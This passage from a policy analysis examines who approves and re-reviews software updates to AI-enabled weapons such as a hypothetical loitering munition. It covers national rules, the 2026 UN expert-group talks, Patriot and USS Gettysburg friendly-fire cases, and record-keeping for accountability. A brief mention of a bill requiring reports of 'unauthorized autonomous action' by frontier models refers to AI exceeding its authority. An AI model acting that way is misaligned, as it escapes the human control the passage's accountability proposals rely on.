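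Little is known about how China approves its weapons. State media reported that new rules on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022, and the published summaries describe performance tests, combat tests, and assessment of equipment in service. In-service assessment could catch a bad update, but the summaries do not specify what tests or reviews, if any, an update triggers. China has joined Additional Protocol I and so must conduct legal reviews, but it has published no procedure for them and no results.

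Public evidence on Russia is equally limited. Russia is also bound by Article 36, and it told the UN talks in 2022 that its defence ministry had adopted a concept for weapons that use AI. No public source identifies the official who would approve a retrained model. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said that human control was important but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

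Israel has published no rule on modifications to its weapons. Reports about Lavender described a threshold that changed during the war, though the army disputes their account of the system. No public record shows whether a lawyer or tester had to review the system again when the threshold changed.

### What the UN expert group agreed

The guiding principles of the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva already extend human responsibility across a weapon's whole life. The group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument" and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

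The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the negotiations, says states "should" conduct legal reviews of new autonomous weapons and of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. The munition's retrained model would plainly qualify if it flagged more tractors, even with the same target list and mission. The draft is clearer on this point than the US Army's rule, which mentions intended use and effects but not the targeting functions. It also calls for tests with realistic simulations, training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and measures against automation bias. Under the draft, a weapon is not to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, including through machine learning in real time.

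Campaigners wanted firmer duties. The group behind Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) wanted the whole text negotiated into a binding instrument.

By the final week, states were arguing over single words. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the main disputes:

| Subject | Positions taken in the final week |
|---|---|
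| Which modifications need review | Mexico and Belgium had concerns about "substantial"; the United Kingdom and Mozambique preferred "material" |
| Whether modifications need their own clause | Ukraine and Peru defended it, Ukraine against proposals to merge or drop it |
| Testing | Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted "realistic" simulations; the United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary" |
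| Predictability | Ukraine and Peru wanted to keep the requirement; Australia, France and Singapore wanted to soften it with a word such as "adequately" |

The choice between "substantial" and "material" could decide whether a lawyer sees the munition's next update. Suppose a retrained model wrongly flags 3% of civilian vehicles where the old one flagged 2%. An engineer could sincerely call one percentage point insubstantial. A lawyer judging whether the change is material would ask if it could have altered the original opinion. It might well have, because in the valley with fifty civilian vehicles for each armoured one, the share of correct proposals drops from about 49% to 39%. The UK delegate argued that legal reviewers already know the standard of materiality.

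A revised draft appeared the day before adoption. It dropped a paragraph under which states would have refrained from making or acquiring autonomous weapons they cannot use lawfully. The United Nations transcript of that session shows that Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the omission. Chile also objected that the draft no longer listed explainability alongside predictability, reliability and traceability. Peru welcomed the draft's provision for reviewing modifications. India thought the paragraph on legal review and the measures to reduce risk needed more discussion, and China mentioned concerns without specifying them.

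The text changed again on the last day. US and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards in a closed meeting, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed in Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. The removed safeguards included requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably and that people review AI-identified targets before a strike. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Austria's public statement a week later fits this account. It complained of deleted paragraphs and of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute, but did not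 name them.

The deleted words were open to a reasonable objection, since no weapon is perfectly predictable and, as the UK delegate pointed out, none of these technical terms has a distinct legal meaning. But the qualifier that Australia, France and Singapore supported would have met that objection without removing the requirement. The Post also noted that the Pentagon's directive contains provisions similar to some of those deleted. A government can waive or rewrite its own policy, which may explain why it would accept a rule at home but resist it in Geneva.

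The talks produced firmer wording on legal reviews. The December draft used "should" in the paragraph on these reviews, but hours before adoption Turkey listed that paragraph among those that used "must". Turkey then said that it read each "must" as restating only the obligations a state already has, according to the United Nations transcript. The stronger verb might therefore add nothing for a state outside Additional Protocol I, such as Turkey. Turkey also said that the text should not require anyone to share source code or training data, which an outside reviewer of an update would probably need.

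The news accounts of the last-day deletions do not mention the clause on modifications, so they don't show whether it survived or how it was worded. A lawyer relying on the clause should quote the adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), not a draft. According to the chair's summary, the agreed measures to reduce risk apply at various stages of a weapon's life and are based on a requirement that its use and anticipated effects can be understood. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but gave enough of a foundation for negotiating a treaty.

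The group's description of an autonomous weapon also affects how upgraded weapons are classified. It covers systems "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by the person operating them. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. Under US policy, by contrast, the classification depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. If an update let the munition choose which vehicles to attack, but the brigade's orders forbade crews to use that ability, the munition could stay semi-autonomous by the US definition. On the chair's reading, it would become an autonomous weapon as soon as the update was installed.

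Aurel Sari raises another difficulty in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The description refers to weapons and components "operating together", but in a network of sensors and launchers, which ones operate together can change from one attack to the next. A radar on another aircraft might count as part of the munition whenever it sends the munition data. States might then have to review the radar, and presumably its software updates, under Article 36. Sari doubts that the drafters clearly intended this.

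### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations. In November the treaty's 128 states parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with its work, and any one of them could block a decision. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

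Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the supporters gave way in steps during the last night. A "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both had been removed.

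On 21 November the conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. The group now has an instrument to write, but because it works by consensus, the states that removed the safeguards in September can block their return. The decision created no new international duty to test, review or re-approve an upgraded weapon.

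### The Political Declaration and the summits

States that want common rules sooner have turned to voluntary texts. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It says states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and test systems throughout their life cycles.

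It also has a sentence on updates, which many national policies lack. It says that for AI that learns or updates continuously, states should ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded, through processes such as monitoring". This resembles the testing rule in the Pentagon's directive, but monitoring is a weaker method. Monitoring the munition in service might reveal that a new model attacks tractors, but only after it has done so. A test on stored pictures could find the fault before release.

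REAIM, a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, has lost signatories over time. The United States and China both supported the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About sixty states endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. The declaration covered human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Tension between the United States and its European allies may explain the low number just as well as anything in the wording.

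### Four questions compared

The table compares these national arrangements with the US ones. None of the outside bodies in the last column routinely approves individual updates, but they can ask questions after an update if they learn about it.

| State | Who approves | At which stages | What triggers re-approval | Who outside the ministry can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Senior officials for certain autonomous weapons, the acquisition chain for others | Before formal development and before fielding | A substantial difference from what officials approved | Congress and its auditors |
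| United Kingdom | Officials whose seniority depends on the assessed risk | Throughout the weapon's life | No published figure; a change that undermines the safety case or legal review | Parliament and the National Audit Office |
| Australia | Usually the service chief, after testing and legal review | From design to evaluation after use | No published figure; legal review continues in service | Parliament and the Auditor-General |
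| France | The ministry, with technical checks by its procurement agency | Development and acceptance | No published threshold | Parliament and the Court of Accounts |
| Netherlands | The minister, on advice | Purchase, and later if the legal opinion requires it | A date or condition in the opinion | Parliament and the Court of Audit |
| China | Military equipment authorities | Performance tests, combat tests and service | Not public | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
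| Russia | Not public for AI-enabled weapons | Not public | Not public | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
| Israel | The military and the defence ministry; details not public | Not public | Not public | Parliament, the State Comptroller and the courts |

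## Who is accountable after an upgrade

In each of these countries, someone signs the approval. If an updated version of the loitering munition later kills the wrong people, an investigator has to work out whether the person who signed can fairly be held accountable and, if not, who can.

### How upgrades could dilute accountability

Every update adds people who have shaped the weapon. By the time the munition attacks, they include the analyst who labelled the pictures of netting, the engineer who retrained the model and the officer who asked for a lower confidence threshold, as well as everyone who worked on the original version. Each has only some of the relevant information. The analyst doesn't know about the threshold, and the officer knows how many tanks the brigade missed but not how the model treats tractors. The official who approved the munition approved an earlier version, based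 on test results that may no longer hold. That leaves the commander, who has to foresee the effects of an attack and may have only a one-line release note to rely on.

The result would be a responsibility gap, since people normally deserve blame only for a harm that they could have foreseen and prevented.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a similar argument in 2004 about machines that learn. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises his argument as saying that people can't predict or control such machines well enough to be responsible for them, so society must either do without the machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow applied this worry to autonomous weapons in 2007. He concluded that it would be unjust to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself for a war crime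 committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon.

A retrained munition is a weaker example of a responsibility gap than the machines Matthias and Sparrow had in mind, because engineers chose to make the change and could test the result before release. The difficulty in assigning responsibility comes more from the way knowledge is split among people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies produced such gaps, known as "the problem of many hands", long before machine learning. They think AI makes the problem worse, since even the people closest to the software may be unable to explain its output. They also distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap.

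| Gap | What is missing | How an update could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody knew enough about the new version to foresee the attack |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The operator can't explain why the munition chose a tractor that it used to ignore |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | A supplier's engineers made the decisive choice, and the ministry can't account for it |
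| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | The engineers look only at how many more tanks the model finds |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. For example, software that displays the reasons for each proposal might help an operator explain an attack, but it gives the engineer no new motive to look for tractors before the release. An update process can probably do most about the gap in active responsibility, because that gap concerns what people do before anyone is hurt.

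### What the state owes

Nearly everyone who shaped the munition works for the same state or sells to it. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation if they break the law of war. A foreign government can make a claim without finding out who lowered the threshold. An update can change who within the state is to blame, but it doesn't reduce the state's liability.

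This is a sound reply to the dilution argument, but only for state responsibility. The claimant has to show a breach, and an honest mistake made after taking all feasible precautions may not be one. Proving a breach also does not settle whether any individual deserves discipline or punishment.

Civil courts may not help the family either. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that built parts of the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both in 1992 because US law bars such suits over combat. Iran brought a separate case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal responsibility. The families received money only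 because their government pursued the claim, and no court ruled on how the ship's crew or equipment performed.

### What commanders can answer for

A commander who receives a new version of a weapon without an explanation can decline to use it near a village. Superiors can fairly ask a commander who uses it anyway to explain that decision. This is a strong argument for holding the commander accountable through military discipline.

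Criminal liability can be hard to establish after an upgrade. The treaty of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a commander who didn't know that the model had changed may have had neither. The treaty also makes commanders answerable for crimes they should have known about, but only crimes committed by their forces, and a munition can't commit a crime. US military law sets a lower standard by punishing negligent dereliction of duty, so a commander who ignored a warning in a release note could face a court-martial. Commanders rarely face civil liability, because US law substitutes the government as the defendant when someone sues over an official's negligence on duty, and the government is immune from suits over combat.

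In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes accepting responsibility for a mistake that others had helped to cause. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his own commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. This was admirable, and it gave his superiors somebody to question. But if Ramos had relied on a retrained model, and an engineer had lowered a threshold the week before, his superiors would not have learned of that change from his admission.

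Senator Schiff's U.S. Senate bill would settle in advance who has to answer for an engagement. It requires the Secretary to ensure that a "designated commander" is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to the choice of target. This commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative command over the weapon. That could be a general several levels above the brigade who has never seen the release notes for an upgrade. Naming one officer prevents people from all blaming each other, but it doesn't mean that the officer had the knowledge a criminal court would look for. And if the programme office told nobody about a change, punishing the commander gives the people who made it no reason to be more careful.

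### Duties of care for developers and approvers

Jovana Davidovic, a University of Iowa professor who studies military ethics, holds developers responsible for the actions of the AI systems they create. She told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that, as systems become more autonomous, "the decisions that developers make ultimately drive outcomes". An engineer who retrains the munition's model has days to test it on tractors, while the operator has seven seconds to act. The same reasoning applies to officials who approve weapons. They aren't expected to inspect millions of parameters, but they can ask whether a tester has tried the new version on civilian vehicles.

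A duty of care requires people to do what a competent person in their job would do. They can breach it without foreseeing the particular accident. This answers much of the dilution argument, under which people are blameless unless they could see the whole chain of events.

The law enforces such duties unevenly. The military can discipline a careless government engineer but not a supplier's staff, whom it can reach mainly through the contract. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that carelessness in an office was a war crime. In civil law, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects a supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. That defence would be harder to use if the supplier installed an unapproved update or kept quiet about a known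 failure. Even then, a lawsuit over an attack in combat might fail, as the *Vincennes* families' did. For state responsibility, a developer's carelessness is mainly useful as evidence that the state didn't take feasible precautions.

The Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate is broadly in line with Davidovic's view. It would keep personnel responsible for the development and deployment of autonomous weapons as well as their use, but it doesn't specify which personnel are responsible for which part.

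Software updates can make it easier to prove who made a decision and why. An army may have no record of who chose the fuse for an artillery shell forty years ago, or the reason for the choice. A software release can come with a date, an author, test results and the approver's name. Prosecutors, disciplinary boards, civil courts and foreign governments all need this kind of evidence, but they may not all get it, because the state can keep the file secret. A signature is also weak evidence of careful review if the official signed two hundred releases that day. A complete file may show that everyone acted reasonably. It would then be wrong to punish anyone, but the state could still explain what happened and help the victims' families.

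### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The causes given in the published findings include settings, training and procedures that different people had chosen, but not a particular update or machine learning. The cases are therefore useful for examining what happens to accountability when many people shape a largely automatic weapon.

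On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, apparently flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The board didn't assign the contributory factors to individuals, so the last column below is an inference.

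| Factor | What the board found | Who could probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and should have been much tighter for Iraq | Whoever set up the software |
| Rules of engagement | They weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft | The commanders who issued them |
| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with too little practice at spotting false alarms | Army training staff |
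| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the surrounding airspace | Deployment planners |
| Identification | The Tornado's transponder, which answers coded radio challenges, had a fault, and the battery lacked the codes for a simpler mode | Maintenance crews and battalion staff |
| Routes | The procedures for returning aircraft didn't take the batteries' positions into account | Air planners |

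If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But waiting would have gone against their training.

US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing procedures. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that it found no negligence and that nobody was charged or disciplined. Central Command's published account attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, while the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". Clearing the crew because they followed the procedures seems fair, but none of these accounts names anyone who answered for the procedures or the overly broad criteria.

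On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, a battery in central Iraq mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also designated the aircraft's track as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the other units more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles fired, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The batteries' agreement was weak confirmation because they used the same kind of radar and software. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that Central Command took more than twenty months to release its findings and decided against disciplinary action.

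According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details. If so, the result was the same for everyone involved, even though one crew had followed the rules and another group of soldiers had broken them. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

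The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, looked at the system as a whole. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties around them. If a system like this mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

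The board also wrote that the main identification system's poor performance was no surprise, because many exercises had already revealed it. It was "puzzled" that a lasting repair never attracted enough support. People knew about the fault, which counts against the idea that accountability fails mainly because nobody knows enough. Apparently nobody had both the duty and the means to fix it, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call a gap in active responsibility.

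### USS *Gettysburg*

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy's findings that the ship's identification system had been failing intermittently and that the crew on watch didn't know it wasn't working. Officials discovered that a related software fault affected other warships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system.

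Investigators still held the captain responsible. They judged his decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, but added that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented it, as Task & Purpose also reported. The Navy relieved him in January 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken accountability actions "across all the operators involved" but declined to publish them. He did not say whether anyone had been held accountable for writing, testing or accepting the faulty software.

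A captain with faulty equipment lost his post while the Patriot crew kept theirs, partly because of what each could have known. The investigators thought the captain was able to understand and reduce the problems with his equipment and crew, whereas the Patriot crew had lost their normal links to the rest of the force. A commander's accountability after an update similarly depends on whether somebody explained the change and whether other information cast doubt on the weapon.

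### An ambulance hit after three updates

Suppose the brigade is using the munition in its supervised mode, and the programme office releases three updates in two months. Update 1 retrains the model to recognise armoured vehicles under netting. Update 2 lowers the confidence threshold from 0.60 to 0.55 because the munition still fails to recognise some tanks. Update 3 adds a second video feed to the operator's screen, and the extra data raise the radio delay from 1 second to 2.5. The operator then has 5.5 seconds to stop an attack instead of 7.

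A week later, the munition dives at a local clinic's ambulance, which the driver had covered with camouflage netting for fear of drones. A camouflaged ambulance is harder to recognise but keeps its protection under the law of war. The operator sees a red cross on the ambulance's side and presses the abort button 6.2 seconds after the first usable picture, but the command arrives too late and two people die.

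Investigators run the recorded pictures through each stored version. All figures here are invented.

| Version | Model's score | Threshold | Time to stop | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 0.31 | 0.60 | 7 s | The munition ignores the ambulance |
| After update 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 7 s | The munition ignores the ambulance |
| After update 2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 7 s | The munition attacks, and the operator stops it |
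| After update 3 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 5.5 s | The munition hits the ambulance |

The ambulance would probably have survived if any one of the three updates had not been made. The old model would have scored it at 0.31, below even the new, lower threshold. The new model scored it at 0.57, which the old threshold would have ruled out. With the old radio delay, the abort command would have arrived in time. The scores are firm evidence because anyone can reproduce them. The claim about the abort is less certain because the operator might have reacted at a different speed with the old screen.

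The investigators then compare what each person had to do with what that person knew.

| Person | Duty | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Disclose known failures | Its engineers saw the new model mark 11 of 60 netted vans as armoured, and left this out of the release note |
| Programme manager | Decide which tests to repeat and who must approve | Classified the lower threshold as a minor setting and ordered no tests |
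| Tester | Measure each version against the requirements | Passed update 1 but warned that no test picture showed a netted van; timed operators for update 3 without the real radio link |
| Lawyer | Check whether the expected effects still match the legal opinion | Read the tester's warning about update 1 and took no action; never heard about updates 2 and 3 |
| Approving official | Set the limits within which others may change the weapon | Approved the baseline and a plan for retraining that didn't mention the threshold |
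| Commander | Use the weapon as approved and take precautions | Had a report of netted ambulances on the clinic road, but drew the map box across it |
| Operator | Stop attacks on wrong targets | Recognised the ambulance and pressed abort within the 7 seconds given in training |

The supplier knew most about the danger. If it broke a contractual duty to disclose known failures, the government can demand compensation or change suppliers. A deliberately false report to the government might also be fraud, but an omission from a release note falls well short of a war crime.

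The programme manager didn't know about the vans but had the power to find out. The recorded reason for update 2, that the brigade was missing half of the netted tanks, justifies hurrying but not skipping a run on stored pictures that would have taken one night. Skipping that run is a matter for discipline. The tester did well on update 1, giving an accurate written warning, but poorly on update 3, because a trial without the radio link can't reveal a delay in it.

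Nobody can fairly blame the lawyer for not reviewing two updates that never arrived. But the lawyer did receive the warning about netted vans, which concerned the kind of effect a legal opinion should cover. The approving official can truthfully say that the munition that hit the ambulance was not the one approved. The official also signed a plan that didn't require anyone to ask before changing the threshold, and should have to explain why to superiors.

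The commander's case depends least on which software version the munition carried, because a report of ambulances under netting was a reason to draw a smaller box with any version. The commander could reply that the approved model ignored such vehicles and nobody had said otherwise. That is only a partial defence, since a model retrained to find vehicles under netting might obviously find the wrong ones. The commander seems likely to face discipline, but a criminal charge would need evidence that the commander recognised the risk to the ambulances and accepted it. Even that might not meet the standard of the International Criminal Court.

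The operator fully met the duty. But if the ground station had logged only the time of the abort command, it might have looked as if the operator saw a red cross, pressed the button too late and was mainly to blame.

The state's responsibility doesn't depend on which of the seven people was careless. The missing tests, the known warning and the badly drawn box together are strong evidence that the state didn't take feasible precautions, so it could owe reparation even if every individual kept their job. No single person knew about all of the vans, the threshold and the delay, so it would be unfair to blame any one of them for the entire chain of events. But at least four of the seven failed in a duty they could have met with what they knew.

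### Records that make tracing possible

This reconstruction is possible only if every engagement log identifies the exact software in use. A product name is not specific enough, and even a model number would not have distinguished update 2 from the version before it, because that update changed only the threshold. The log should identify the model, the settings and the operator's interface. Engineers can identify each of these with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. Preferably, an office outside the programme should keep the old versions, so that the people under investigation don't control the evidence. In 2003 the Defense Science Board often had too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot failures.

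The manager should also record the reason for each change before its release, because a reason written after a strike is likely to be a defence of the decision. The record helps a disciplinary board distinguish a manager who weighed a risk from one who overlooked it.

A named person has to approve the release, and the record should list what that person had seen. If the approver of update 1 had seen the tester's warning, they accepted the risk by signing. If the warning never reached them, the question is whether the person who held it back is accountable.

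Finally, operators need notice of what changed, with proof that they received it. They should have learned from the notice for update 3 that they now had 5.5 seconds. They might then have refused to use the munition near the road, or complained that the weapon no longer met its requirement.

Schiff's bill would require records of target selection data, decision logic, the operator's actions and the designated commander, in enough detail for a later review. It doesn't expressly require records of the software version, the reason for an update or the notice to operators. A programme office that kept only the listed records might be able to explain how the munition selected the ambulance, but not who had made that selection possible.

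### The proposed incident repository

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would also create an incident repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, Arms Control Today reported. The committee sent the bill, S. 4784, to the full Senate on 15 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the repository and called the bill's safeguards "initial steps" (Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*).

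Near misses are most important to report after an update. Suppose ten brigades receive update 2, and in each of them an operator stops one attack on a netted van. Each brigade sees a single odd event, which is easy to forget because the operator stopped the attack. Ten such reports in a month, all with the same version number, would give the programme office a reason to withdraw the update before an operator fails to stop an attack in time. This pattern would not show up in the repository if reports named only the weapon.

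Mondaq's *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DOD* describes a related scheme, proposed by a House subcommittee, that would take reports from contractors' staff as well as the department's own. It would cover events in which an AI system causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, and weaknesses that create safety risks. An engineer at the supplier who was uneasy about the 11 vans could then report the result. Gillibrand's bill, also before the U.S. Congress, would give frontier suppliers a reporting duty that includes "unauthorized autonomous action" by a model.

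It is uncertain whether the repository will become law. The U.S. House of Representatives text of 8 December lists no incident repository in its titles on procurement and on research and testing, though a later title could contain one.

A repository also has to help people learn from failures without preventing punishment. Operators will report few near misses if each report can end their careers, but a promise never to punish anyone would protect a supplier that hid its test results. After serious aircraft accidents, the US Air Force holds separate investigations for these purposes. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, while another board gathers evidence that commanders and courts may use. The repository could similarly promise confidentiality for an operator's account of a near miss, while leaving the version numbers, test results and approvals open to any investigator.
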